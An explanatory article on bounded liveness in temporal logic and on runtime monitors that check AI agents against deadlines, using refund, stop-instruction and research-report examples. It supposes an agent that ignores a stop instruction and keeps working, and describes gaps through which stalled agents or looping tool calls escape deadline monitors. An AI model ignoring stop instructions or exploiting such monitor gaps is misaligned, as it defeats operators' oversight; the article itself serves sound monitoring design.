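# Bounded liveness: replacing "eventually" with deadlines in requirements on AI agents

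## Why can no finite record break an "eventually" requirement?

A liveness requirement for a system that runs over time is that something must happen eventually. Bounded liveness adds a deadline. The idea belongs to formal verification, a branch of computer science which involves writing requirements in logic and checking programs against them. It also applies to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a payment system or a web search.

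People who deploy agents often write "eventually" requirements, usually without using the word. For example, a customer-service agent must confirm every refund it issues, an agent must stop after its operator sends a stop instruction, and a research agent must finish the report that a user ordered. None of these requirements gives a deadline, which makes them hard to check. Suppose the agent issued a refund an hour ago and has sent no confirmation. It may have dropped the matter, or it may be about to write the message, and the log so far is the same either way. Better logging would not help, and explaining why takes a little notation.

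### Traces and three operators

A trace is the ordered record of what an agent and its environment do, including messages, tool calls and results. A prefix is the finite part of the trace seen so far. Logicians usually take the whole trace to be infinite, because many systems, such as a server or an agent that watches a mailbox, have no planned end. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes a run that ends infinite by repeating its final state forever.

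Linear temporal logic, or LTL, extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to later steps of a trace. Three of them are enough here.

- G, "always": G p holds at a step if p holds there and at every later step. With "over-limit" for a refund above the permitted amount, G ¬over-limit means that the agent never issues one.
- F, "eventually": F p holds at a step if p holds there or at some later step. F confirm means that a confirmation comes sooner or later.
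- X, "next": X p holds at a step if p holds at the step right after it. X confirm means that the very next step is a confirmation.

Whoever writes the requirement decides what counts as a step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines a step as one of the agent's own actions, so X refers to the agent's next action, not to the result of the current tool call.

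Combining the operators turns the refund requirement into G(refund → F confirm), which means that whenever the agent issues a refund, a confirmation comes at that step or later. The stop requirement, G(stop → F halted), and the research task, G(order → F report), have the same form. Formulas of this form are response requirements, with a trigger on the left of the arrow and a response on the right. The refund formula does not pair each confirmation with its refund, so one message sent after three refunds satisfies the requirement for all three. Requiring one confirmation per refund means adding an identifier to the events to match them.

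### Safety and liveness

The distinction between safety and liveness goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property requires that something not happen, and a liveness property requires that something happen. His example of liveness was that a program given correct input will terminate, which is close to what the user wants from the research agent. Lamport later recalled that he was generalising from Robert Floyd's 1967 work on programs that run once and stop. Floyd had proved that such a program can stop only with a correct result, and that it does stop. Lamport needed wider notions because few programs with several processes running at once were supposed to stop.

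Alpern and Schneider turned the two phrases into definitions. A requirement P is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite prefix α such that αβ breaks P for every continuation β. In other words, nothing that happens after α can make the trace satisfy P. A requirement P is a liveness property if every finite prefix α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies P, so no finite prefix is enough to break it.

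They also argued that nobody could sensibly widen the second definition. If some prefix had no continuation that satisfied a supposed liveness property, that prefix would itself be a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property would be at least partly a safety property.

The limit on refund amounts is a safety requirement. Once the agent has refunded $500 against a limit of $100, no later event can undo the violation. The requirement to confirm refunds is a liveness requirement. It is an instance of "guaranteed service", which *Defining Liveness* gives as an example of liveness and which means that every request for service eventually gets it.

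Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose the research agent must use only approved sources until it delivers its report. The safety part is that it uses no unapproved source before delivery, and a single log entry can show a violation. The liveness part is that it delivers the report, and no finite log can show a violation of that because the agent could still deliver later.

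### The refund argument, step by step

Any prefix in which the agent has issued a refund and no confirmation has followed can be extended with one confirmation and then continued forever with no further refunds. Every refund in the resulting infinite trace has a confirmation after it, so G(refund → F confirm) holds for the whole trace. The prefix therefore did not break the requirement.

This argument works however long the prefix is and however long the customer has been waiting. If no refund is pending, a continuation without refunds is enough to satisfy the requirement. So no prefix breaks it.

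No prefix can establish the requirement either. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves this for the general request-and-acknowledge form. Any prefix can be continued with acknowledgements forever, which satisfies the requirement, or with requests forever, which violates it. The bare formula F confirm can be established, since one confirmation satisfies it permanently. Adding the G in front applies the requirement to every refund, so a later refund could still go unconfirmed.

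There is an assumption in the argument, which is that any continuation might happen. Somebody who knows how a program works can rule some continuations out, and that is how computer scientists have traditionally established liveness. They prove it from the code. The usual method, which Alpern and Schneider describe as a well-foundedness argument, is to find a quantity that keeps falling as the program runs and cannot fall forever, such as the number of requests left in a queue that accepts no new ones. For an agent driven by a language model it is hard to see what that quantity would be. Whoever oversees such an agent mostly has the record to go on, and on liveness the record alone decides very little. (Whether "eventually" is then worth requiring at all is a matter of dispute.)

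### Four verdicts

A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a requirement is met. The most cautious design can report satisfied, violated or undecided. For the refund requirement, it reports "undecided" after every event. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) considered this a poor result for a kind of requirement so common in practice.

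They wanted a monitor to obey two rules. It should never give a final verdict while some continuation could still change it, and it should give the final verdict as soon as no continuation could. A monitor that can answer only yes or no has to break the first rule. Their solution keeps the two final verdicts and splits "undecided" in two, according to how things would stand if the trace stopped at this moment. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, apply the same scheme to business processes. The names vary between papers, but the four verdicts come to this:

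- Permanently satisfied: the requirement holds, and no continuation can break it.
- Permanently violated: the requirement fails, and no continuation can repair it.
- Currently satisfied: the requirement would hold if the trace stopped here, but some continuation breaks it.
- Currently violated: the requirement would fail if the trace stopped here, but some continuation repairs it.

Here is a refund trace of five events, with the verdicts on three requirements after each event. The limit on a single refund is $100.

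| Event | G(refund → F confirm) | F confirm | G ¬over-limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer asks for money back | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 2. Agent refunds $30 | currently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 3. Agent updates the order record | currently violated | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 4. Agent sends a confirmation | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
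| 5. Agent refunds $500 | currently violated | permanently satisfied | permanently violated |

In each of the last two columns, the verdict becomes final, and a monitor can then stop checking that requirement. The verdict in the refund column keeps changing, and would continue to change however long the trace became.

For a response requirement, "currently violated" means only that an obligation is still open, so it shouldn't be treated as an alarm. A good agent gets this verdict after every refund until it sends the confirmation. An agent that has dropped the confirmation altogether gets the same verdict during that time. The monitor provides a useful list of open obligations, but it cannot distinguish a slow agent from a negligent one.

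Amjad and colleagues complain more generally that the two provisional verdicts can depend on when the observation stops. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever. The light meets the requirement that it be on infinitely often, G F on. Yet the verdict is "currently satisfied" if the observation stops during a flash and "currently violated" if it stops a moment later, when the light is off. This happens because the provisional verdicts treat the trace as though it ended when the observation did.

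### When the session ends

Some traces end, as when a customer closes the chat, or the research agent hands in its report and the program exits. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that infinite traces are the wrong model for business processes, because people expect each run of a process to reach one of its end states. They use LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them over a trace with a last step. While the session runs, a monitor gives the same four kinds of verdict. When the session ends, no continuations remain, so the provisional verdict becomes final.

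So the refund requirement can be judged once the session closes. If the session in the table closes after event 4, the agent has met the requirement, but if it closes after event 3 or event 5, the agent has broken it. Xiao and colleagues also judge AI agents at the close of a session, counting a confirmation still pending then as a failure.

This works because F has a different meaning under LTLf, where F confirm means "a confirmation comes before the session ends". That is a deadline, but nobody chose it. The session may end because the customer lost patience, the agent ran out of its token budget, or a server crashed. A refund issued in the first minute of a three-hour session has almost three hours to be confirmed, while a refund issued as the last action has no time.

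Other formulas change meaning even more on finite traces. On an infinite trace, "always eventually p" requires p to keep recurring, while "eventually always p" requires p to hold at every step from some point on. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) notes that on a finite trace, both require only that p hold at the last step. Suppose an operator wants the agent to keep checking for stop instructions and writes G F check ("always eventually check"). Over a finite session, an agent that checked at every step except the last would fail, while one that checked only at the last step would pass.

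Even the rule that a pending obligation counts as a failure is a choice. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (2023) rejects that rule for its own setting and uses a more lenient reading, which accepts a finite trace if some extension of it would have satisfied the eventuality. Under that reading, a log that ends with a refund unconfirmed passes. Which reading fits depends on why the log ends. If a customer chat has closed for good, no confirmation will arrive within that session, so the strict reading seems right. If somebody exported the log at midnight while the agent was still working, it would be a mistake to count open obligations as failures, because the agent could still meet them. The two logs can be identical event for event, unless one of them records the end of the session.

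An agent that runs continuously never reaches a last step, so LTLf never gives a final verdict on its open obligations. The worst case is an agent that ignores a stop instruction and keeps working. Ignoring the instruction keeps the session open, and the monitor can't report the violation until the session ends. An operator can kill the process, and the monitor will then report that the agent broke G(stop → F halted), but by then the operator has already had to detect the fault without the monitor.

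## How does a deadline turn the requirement into a safety property?

A monitor can help the operator whose agent ignores a stop instruction if the operator specifies how long the agent may take to stop. This limit is attached to the temporal operator F. The formula F≤k p holds at step i if p holds at some step from i to i + k, inclusive. G(stop → F≤3 halted) therefore gives the agent until the third step after the instruction to halt.

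For any fixed k, this operator only abbreviates something that LTL can already express. With k = 3 it stands for

F≤3 p = p ∨ X p ∨ X X p ∨ X X X p

where ∨ means "or". In words, p holds now, or one step from now, or two, or three. Pulling out the shared X operators gives a shorter version of the same formula, p ∨ X(p ∨ X(p ∨ X p)).

If p fails now, F≤3 p becomes F≤2 p at the next step. If p keeps failing, that becomes F≤1 p and then F≤0 p, which is just p. If p fails there too, the original formula is false. Plain F p stays the same each time p fails, so an agent can put p off forever.

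A requirement without a deadline can permit absurd behaviour. Heim and Dimitrova give an example in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* of a controller for the front door of an office building. The door must be locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and if there is a fire it must eventually open. A controller can meet all three requirements by leaving the door locked during a fire at night and opening it in the morning.

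### Why nothing repairs a missed deadline

The bounded response requirement, G(trigger → F≤k response), is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair.

1. Take any trace that breaks the requirement. At some step i, the trigger occurs and F≤k response fails.
2. By the definition of F≤k, there is no response at any of the steps i, i + 1, ..., i + k.
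3. Let α be the prefix that ends with step i + k. A continuation β adds steps after i + k and changes none of the earlier ones. The trace αβ still has a trigger at step i and no response by step i + k, so it breaks the requirement whatever β contains.

Without a deadline, adding a confirmation to the end of the prefix could always satisfy the requirement for an open refund. With the deadline, a confirmation after step i + k is too late.

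As with the unbounded version, no prefix can establish the requirement. A monitor for it therefore reports "undecided" for as long as the agent behaves well, and "violated" once the agent misses a deadline. Under the scheme with four verdicts, "currently violated" can now last for at most k steps in a row. By then the response has arrived, or the verdict has become "permanently violated". (The deadline also makes the requirement stronger, since a system can answer every trigger eventually without keeping to any fixed bound.)

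### A monitor that counts down

The monitor for G(refund → F≤k confirm) needs to keep only one number, the count of steps that remain. The counter starts switched off. At each step, the monitor applies the first of these rules that fits, assuming that k is at least 1:

1. If a confirmation occurs, switch the counter off.
2. If the counter is running, subtract one. If that leaves zero, report a violation.
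3. If a refund occurs, set the counter to k.

The monitor ignores a second refund that arrives while the counter is running. This is correct because any confirmation discharges every open refund in this formula. The oldest open refund has the earliest deadline, so a confirmation that meets that deadline also meets the others.

Restarting the counter at each new refund would be a mistake. With k = 3, an agent that issued a refund every second step and never confirmed any would keep the counter alternating between 3 and 2, and the monitor would never report a violation.

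If each confirmation must match its own refund, the requirement becomes G(refund(n) → F≤k confirm(n)) for every refund number n, and the monitor must run a separate counter for each open refund. The table shows the steps remaining after each event with a single counter and with separate counters, on the same trace with k = 3.

| Step | Event | Single counter | Counter for refund 1 | Counter for refund 2 |
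|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer complains about two orders | off | off | off |
| 2 | Agent issues refund 1 | 3 | 3 | off |
| 3 | Agent issues refund 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Agent confirms refund 2 | off | 1 | off |
| 5 | Agent updates the order record | off | 0, violated | off |
| 6 | Agent confirms refund 1 | off | violated | off |

The single counter switches off at step 4 and reports no violation. The matched counters report a violation at step 5, three steps after refund 1, and the confirmation at step 6 doesn't undo it. Each monitor is correct for its own formula. But the matched counters check what matters to a customer waiting to hear about refund 1, and an operator who chose the single counter because it was simpler would miss this case.

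Neither design needs much memory. The single counter has k + 2 states: off, the values from 1 to k, and violated. If the agent can issue at most one refund per step, at most k matched counters can run at once without a violation, because each starts at a different step and runs out within k steps.

### What a long deadline does to the formula

Some logics allow a requirement to contain deadlines but no open-ended "eventually". Zhu, Vardi and colleagues studied one of these, Safety LTL, in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) because it often matters how soon the required event happens, and "eventually" sets no time limit.

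Safety LTL drops the operator "until". The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q eventually holds and that p holds at every step before then, so F q is the special case in which p is always true. Safety LTL also allows "not" only directly in front of basic statements such as confirm, because F p could otherwise be written as ¬G¬p. The remaining operators include X and G, and every formula built under these rules is a safety property.

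A deadline in Safety LTL has to be written with nested X operators. For a deadline of k steps, the first expansion above has k + 1 copies of p and 0 + 1 + ... + k = k(k + 1)/2 uses of X, which is 5,050 for k = 100. The factored version uses X only k times. If a step lasts one second, a deadline of a day needs 86,400 uses of X in the factored formula, while the number 86,400 takes 17 binary digits. Doubling the deadline doubles the length of the factored formula but adds only one digit to the number, which is why Heim and Dimitrova describe the expanded version as exponentially larger.

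Extended Bounded Response LTL solves the writing problem by keeping the deadline as a number. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* to combine bounded operators with unbounded ones of the "always" kind, as G(refund → F≤k confirm) requires. Its bounded "until" takes both a lower and an upper limit, so a requirement can also specify, for example, a response between two and five steps after the trigger.

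The bounded "until" makes formulas shorter but doesn't let them express anything new. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) defines it as shorthand for nested X operators, so Safety LTL can express everything that Extended Bounded Response LTL can. Neither logic can express F confirm with no deadline. Geatti, in the thesis *Temporal Logic Specifications*, proved that Extended Bounded Response LTL can express every safety property that LTL can if it also has operators that refer to past steps. Without those operators, it can express only some of these properties.

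Software can still end up with a long formula if it expands the number into X operators while it works. Heim and Dimitrova avoid this with a countdown timer. Expanding F≤50 p step by step produces 51 formulas, from F≤50 p down to F≤0 p, which they replace with one formula and one timer of duration 51. The counter monitor works the same way, so it never needs the expanded formula.

### Deadlines in seconds

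A customer waiting for a confirmation notices how many minutes pass, not how many steps the agent takes. A deadline measured in time requires a timestamp on every entry in the trace and a logic that can refer to those timestamps. Whether to count steps, seconds or tokens is a separate choice.

The best-known extension of LTL with time bounds is metric temporal logic, which Ouaknine and Worrell credit to Koymans in *Towards a Theory of Time-Bounded Verification*. It attaches time intervals to LTL's operators. F≤d p holds at an entry with timestamp t if p holds at that entry, or at a later one whose timestamp is at most t + d. With d = 60 seconds, G(refund → F≤d confirm) requires the agent to confirm each refund within a minute. The interval can also have a lower bound, so F[3,4] p requires p to hold at some entry between 3 and 4 time units from now.

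Engineers use the bounded response formula as a template. *Bounded Response*, which describes the template, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units of starting to assume there is a malfunction.

In real time, the monitor stores a deadline instead of a counter. If any confirmation discharges all open refunds, the monitor stores the timestamp of the oldest open refund plus d. If each confirmation must match its own refund, the monitor stores one deadline per open refund, and the list no longer has a maximum length, because the logic doesn't limit how many refunds an agent can issue within 60 seconds. The same problem arises for timed automata, which are abstract machines with clocks. Ouaknine and Worrell point out that such a machine may need an unbounded number of clocks to track the delay from every event of a given kind.

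Putting a deadline on every "eventually" also makes it easier to check whether any trace could satisfy a whole set of requirements. No algorithm can do this for every formula of metric temporal logic (MTL). In *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, Ouaknine and Worrell proved that an algorithm exists for Safety MTL, the part of the logic in which every "until" and "eventually" has a finite time limit. Their earlier proof that full MTL is undecidable depended on a formula of the form G F p, "always eventually p", which Safety MTL excludes.

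### The assumption that time passes

When the deadline is in steps, the proof that bounded response is a safety property uses the prefix that ends at step i + k, which every infinite trace has. If the deadline is in seconds, the proof must also assume that the trace has an entry with a timestamp later than the deadline, because an infinite trace might not have one.

Suppose an agent has 60 seconds to confirm a refund that it issued at time 0. It makes tool calls at 30 seconds, 45, 52.5, 56.25, and so on, each time using up half of the remaining time, and never sends a confirmation. The trace has infinitely many entries, all before the 60-second mark. The whole trace violates the requirement, but every finite prefix ends while the agent could still confirm in time, so no finite prefix shows the violation. If such traces are possible, bounded response is not a safety property.

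Computer scientists call such a trace a Zeno run. Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) dealt with the problem by defining safety relative to an assumption. Let A be the set of traces that satisfy the assumption. A requirement is a safety property relative to A if every trace in A that breaks it has a finite prefix such that every trace in A starting with that prefix also breaks it.

For real time, the assumption is that timestamps never decrease and that they eventually pass every value. A trace that satisfies this assumption but breaks the requirement has a trigger at some time t and no response by t + d. Because timestamps eventually pass every value, some later entry has a timestamp beyond t + d. No continuation of the prefix ending with that entry can meet the requirement, because timestamps never decrease and any further response would be late. Henzinger's thesis, *Temporal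 Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991), contains the full argument.

Henzinger also shows what happens without progress, using a simpler run than the one with shrinking gaps. The clock is stuck at zero, and the infinite trace records the trigger at time 0 over and over, with no response. Any finite prefix of this trace could still continue with a response at time 0, which would be within any deadline.

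So the requirement still contains an "eventually", but it applies to the clock. Abadi and Lamport (1992), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, make this explicit by treating time as an ordinary variable called *now*. A deadline is then a rule that *now* may not pass a certain value until the required action has happened. This rule alone allows behaviours in which time stops and the action never happens. They can exclude such behaviours with a separate liveness condition, that *now* eventually exceeds any given number. Together, the rule and the condition imply that the action happens, because otherwise *now* could never pass the deadline.

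This trade helps anyone who oversees an AI agent, because it is much easier to argue that a working clock will eventually reach 12:01 than that a language model will eventually send a confirmation. Henzinger describes a similar benefit for people who write proofs: they can state the requirement as a liveness property, which is more intuitive, and then verify it with the simpler methods for safety.

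Some combinations of time limits can be met only if time stops. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation within five minutes of each refund, while another forbids any confirmation until a fraud check has run for ten minutes. An agent that issues a refund can obey both rules for five minutes, but then it must break one. Abadi and Lamport call a specification Zeno if it lets a system reach a state from which the clock cannot keep advancing without a violation. They also proved that a specification with finitely many time limits on individual actions is not Zeno under certain conditions, including that every maximum delay is greater than zero and that no action has a minimum delay longer than its maximum. A designer can check those two conditions from a list of the limits.

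### Why the monitor needs its own clock

A monitor that only reads a log measures time by the log's timestamps, which can stop even though physical time continues. Suppose an agent issues a refund at 12:00:00, writes one more entry at 12:00:10, and then crashes. The monitor runs only when an entry arrives, so its last calculation is that 10 of the 60 seconds have passed. Alpern and Schneider's convention extends a run that ends by repeating its final state forever. Applied to this log, it gives every further entry the timestamp 12:00:10, which is a version of Henzinger's stuck clock. The deadline was meant to catch omissions, but the monitor misses this one because the agent has stopped completely.

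An agent on real hardware can't make infinitely many tool calls in a minute, because every call takes some time. A simulated test can have a related fault if its artificial clock moves only when the agent calls a "wait" tool. An agent that keeps looping through its other tools then never reaches any deadline.

The monitor needs a source of time that doesn't depend on the agent. Abadi and Lamport keep the steps that advance the clock separate from the steps of the program. The monitor can do the same by setting an alarm on its own clock for each stored deadline. Or a separate process can write a heartbeat, an entry containing only the time, to the log at regular intervals.

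With a heartbeat every 15 seconds, the crashed agent's log continues with entries at 12:00:15, 12:00:30 and so on. A confirmation at 12:01:00 would still meet the 60-second deadline, so the monitor reports a violation only at the next heartbeat, at 12:01:15. In general, with a heartbeat every h seconds, the monitor reports a violation at most h seconds after the deadline.

The agent's own process shouldn't write the heartbeat, because a crash would then stop the heartbeat along with the agent. An alarm is simpler to set up, but it can go off while a confirmation sent in time is still on its way to the monitor. A heartbeat avoids this if the log delivers all entries in timestamp order. Once a heartbeat from after the deadline has arrived, any confirmation from before the deadline must have arrived too.

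Deadlines in steps have the same gap. If a step is one of the agent's own actions, a stuck agent takes no steps, so its counter doesn't advance. Under G(stop → F≤3 halted), an agent that responds to the stop instruction by starting a three-hour tool call has used only one of its three steps. The monitor could also count heartbeats as steps, but then the 3 would no longer be a limit on the agent's actions.

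## What is lost when a number replaces "eventually"?

A deadline only makes a requirement stricter. F≤k p implies F p for every k, but an agent that takes four steps to confirm meets the original requirement and misses a deadline of three steps.

A larger k would accommodate that agent, but for some agents no k is large enough. Suppose an agent rereads its whole log, one entry per step, before sending each confirmation. The log keeps growing, so each customer waits longer than the one before. Every refund eventually gets a confirmation, so G(refund → F confirm) holds. But if refunds keep coming, one will eventually miss whatever deadline the operator picks. It helps to know whether the agent can meet any fixed deadline before choosing one.

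### When a bound must exist

Suppose an agent follows a fixed workflow with n states, and the current state alone determines which states can come next. Suppose also that every path through the workflow is a possible behaviour, including paths that go round a loop forever. If the response always follows the trigger in such a system, it does so within n steps:

1. Suppose, for contradiction, that on some trace the trigger occurs at step i and there is no response at any step from i to i + n.
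2. Those are n + 1 steps, and the workflow has only n states, so it is in the same state at two of them.
3. Whatever the workflow did between those two steps, it can do again, because it is back where it was. It can go round this loop forever.
4. That gives a trace with a trigger and no response at all, which contradicts the assumption that the response always follows.

*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) uses the same bound. If k is at least the number of states in a system, all of the system's traces satisfy F p exactly when they all satisfy F≤k p. For a workflow with 40 states, replacing "eventually" with "within 40 steps" therefore doesn't change whether the workflow meets the requirement.

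However, the bound can be far too large to use. Suppose a language model takes up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) as input, from a vocabulary of 100,000. It has about 10^500,000 possible inputs, and if each counts as a state, a deadline of that many steps would never arrive in practice.

### Three states and no bound

The cycle argument works when a single state can show that the response has come, as a confirmation does. *From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, gives a three-state system where the argument fails. The requirement is F G q, "eventually always q", which means that from some step on, q always holds.

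In one version, an agent looks after a website that starts online. The agent may install an update after any number of steps, or never. The update takes the site offline for exactly one step, and after that the site stays online forever. The three states are "online, not yet updated", "offline" and "online, updated".

F G online holds on every trace. If the agent never installs the update, the site is always online, and if it does, the site stays online from the next step. But for every k, F≤k G online fails on a trace where the agent installs the update so that the site is offline at step k + 1. On that trace, G online is false at every step up to k because the outage is still to come.

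The cycle argument doesn't produce a violation here, even though the first state repeats for as long as the agent delays. If the agent stays in that loop forever, it never installs the update, and the site is always online. The first state alone doesn't determine whether "online from now on" holds, because that depends on what the agent does later.

No single k is large enough for every trace of this system, although each trace has some k that is. Kupferman and colleagues find this troubling because designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound I haven't worked out".

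### Waiting for a person

Simple response requirements can also lose their bound if they depend on an assumption about someone else. Suppose the agent must ask a supervisor before it issues a large refund, and then waits in one state until the supervisor answers. One possible path stays in that state forever, so G(ask → F answer) fails.

The designer might reasonably add the assumption that the supervisor always answers eventually. This is a fairness assumption, which excludes traces on which something could happen but is postponed forever. The requirement then holds, but there is still no bound, because for every k the assumption allows a trace on which the supervisor answers after k + 1 steps. Step 3 of the cycle argument now fails because, although the waiting state repeats, the assumption excludes the trace that repeats it forever.

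Two states, waiting and answered, are enough to distinguish "eventually" from every deadline. An operator who imposes a deadline anyway will blame the agent for a supervisor's delay in answering, unless the deadline pauses while the agent waits for a person.

Van Glabbeek (2019) warns in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* that proofs of liveness often need fairness assumptions, and that in many situations these lead to false conclusions. For example, a proof that assumes a supervisor will eventually reply concludes that the customer will get an answer, even if the supervisor has left the company.

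### Requiring a bound without naming it

A designer may want to rule out waits that grow without limit but not know what the limit should be. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, point out that this is common when software constructs the system from its requirements, because designers usually don't know in advance what response time is achievable.

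Kupferman and colleagues designed the logic PROMPT-LTL for this purpose. It adds an operator Fₚ, "promptly eventually", to LTL. A system satisfies G(refund → Fₚ confirm) if there is some k such that all its traces satisfy G(refund → F≤k confirm). The same k must work for every trace and for every Fₚ in the formula. The website agent satisfies F G online but not Fₚ G online, and the agent that rereads its log does not satisfy G(refund → Fₚ confirm).

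Trying bounds of k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would never show that a system has no bound. Kupferman and colleagues avoid this search by colouring each step of a trace green or red, which divides the trace into blocks of a single colour. They require each response to come within two blocks, so if no block is longer than k steps, no wait is longer than 2k. They then drop the limit on block length and require only that the colours keep alternating, so every block ends.

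By itself, this would allow blocks to grow without limit. They cannot do so when the system follows a strategy with n states, because a block of more than n + 1 steps would contain a loop, and the system could stay in that loop and never change colour. The waits are therefore at most 2n + 2 steps. To check an existing system, the algorithm looks for a violation in which every block contains a repeated state. Repeating the steps between the two visits to that state can make each block as long as desired, so a single such violation shows that no bound k holds.

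Promptness turns out to cost little extra in computation. Kupferman and colleagues proved the following:

- Checking whether a given system satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. The running time is exponential in the length of the formula and linear in the size of the system.
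- Deciding whether any system could satisfy the formula whatever its environment does is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow doubly exponentially with the formula.

Both problems are in the same complexity classes for ordinary LTL.

They also treat the case where the system relies on something else being prompt, as an agent relies on its supervisor. The useful statement is then that for every limit on how long the supervisor takes, there is a limit on how long the agent takes, where both limits are unknown. If the supervisor always answers within b steps and the agent needs three steps after each answer, the total is at most b + 3. Checking statements of this form is also PSPACE-complete.

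One weakness of promptness for an operator is that the bound can exist but be too large to be useful. Kupferman and colleagues give formulas, whose length grows linearly with n, that describe an n-bit counter and require it to reach its highest value, 2ⁿ − 1, promptly. The counter meets this requirement, but with n = 20 it takes more than a million steps.

Worse, a monitor can never report that an agent has broken the requirement, because the unnamed bound could be longer than any wait so far. Promptness is therefore no more useful than plain "eventually" to someone who has only the log, though it does help someone who can analyse the system's design.

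A monitor can at least measure how long requests wait. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues) treats the maximum response time as a quantity that each trace has, without setting a deadline. After any prefix, a monitor knows the longest wait so far, counting requests that are still open. This figure can only rise, so the monitor can refute the claim "no wait exceeds 50" as soon as one does. No finite record can refute any claim about the average response time when it is defined, as in the paper, as a limit over the whole infinite trace.

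### Changing the assumption instead

The assumption in the supervisor example caused trouble because it allowed delays of any length. In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger propose the stronger assumption that every trace has some unknown bound k such that nothing stays possible for more than k steps in a row without happening. A supervisor who takes one step over the first answer, two over the second, three over the third, and so on satisfies ordinary fairness but not finitary fairness.

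One of their examples is a program with a counter x that starts at zero. The program may add 1 to x any number of times before switching to a second phase. In that phase, each step either does nothing or subtracts 1, and the program stops when x is back at zero. Ordinary fairness guarantees that the program stops, since it can't put off the switch or a subtraction forever. But x may have reached any size before the switch, so the number of steps has no limit.

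Now suppose that no possible action waits for more than b steps. The program adds at most b times, switches once, and idles at most b times before each of at most b subtractions. The total is at most b + 1 + b(b + 1) = (b + 1)² steps, which is 121 when b = 10. The proof doesn't require knowing b, and the formula shows how the running time depends on it.

The assumption is quite realistic for computers. If a scheduler, the program that decides which process runs next, has finite memory and never neglects a process forever, the cycle argument shows that there is a limit to how long it can neglect one. Alur and Henzinger also proved that finitary fairness is equivalent to assuming that each action's duration has fixed but unknown upper and lower limits.

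The stronger assumption makes some impossible tasks possible. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson had proved that under ordinary fairness, processes cannot be sure of reaching agreement on a value if even one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger solve the problem under finitary fairness with an algorithm that works in rounds. A process that finds a conflict in round r idles for r steps before it goes on. Once r exceeds the unknown bound, every other working process has had time to act, and the conflict ends. (The algorithm has no fixed limit on its memory, and they show that none with finite memory can work.)

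It is less clear that the finitary assumption suits people or language models. A human supervisor is not a scheduler with a small memory, and a language model usually picks its next token partly at random. Alur and Henzinger exclude random choice in a footnote. A scheduler that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin is fair with probability 1 but satisfies the finitary assumption with probability 0.

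An agent that sends the confirmation with probability ½ at each step after a refund will almost surely confirm every refund. Over an endless series of refunds, though, it will also almost surely miss any fixed deadline at least once. A deadline could still suit this agent well in practice, because the chance that a given refund is unconfirmed after 20 steps is about one in a million.

### Exact conversions with no chosen number

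For systems with finitely many states, there are ways to turn "eventually" into a safety requirement that lose nothing and don't ask anyone to pick a deadline. The method of Biere and colleagues looks for loops. In a finite system, if F p can fail at all, it can fail on a trace that runs for a while and then repeats a loop forever, with p at no step. Their software searches for such a trace:

1. At one step, it saves a copy of the system's complete state. It considers every possible choice of this step.
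2. It keeps a flag that records whether p has occurred since the start of the trace.
3. If the system returns to the saved state while the flag is still off, it reports a violation.

"Whenever the saved state recurs, p has already occurred" is a safety requirement, and it holds exactly when F p holds in the original system. The method extends to all of LTL and to fairness assumptions. With a fairness assumption, a loop counts as a violation only if it satisfies the assumption, so the loop in which the supervisor never answers doesn't count.

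Saving a state and a flag enlarges the system to be checked, from n states to as many as 2n(n + 1), or 3,280 for a workflow with 40. Biere and colleagues tried the method on the part of the FireWire standard in which connected devices elect a leader. On the correct version of the protocol, the method needed up to six times as much time and memory as the usual liveness check. But it lets people use tools that can check only safety, and it finds the shortest possible counterexamples.

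A standard translation puts any LTL requirement into the form F G q, meaning that a suitable signal q eventually holds for good. The website example shows why counting the steps until then won't work. In *A Liveness Checking Algorithm that Counts*, Claessen and Sörensson instead count how many times q is false. The site goes offline once, however late the agent installs the update, so the count is 1.

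In a finite system that satisfies F G q, the number of times q can be false always has a limit. If q could be false more times than there are states, some state with q false would recur, and the system could return to it forever. The k-liveness algorithm uses safety checks to test whether q is false at most 0 times, then at most 1, and so on, until it finds a limit that holds. If the requirement is false, no limit holds and the algorithm never stops, so it is paired with a separate search for counterexamples.

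In their tests on hardware designs, the limits the software needed were often below 10. On one design the count had reached 625 when time ran out, but after a preprocessing step derived some extra assumptions, a limit of 0 was enough. Giving the software the right limit in advance made it much slower than working up from zero. They suspect that each failed attempt provides information about the system.

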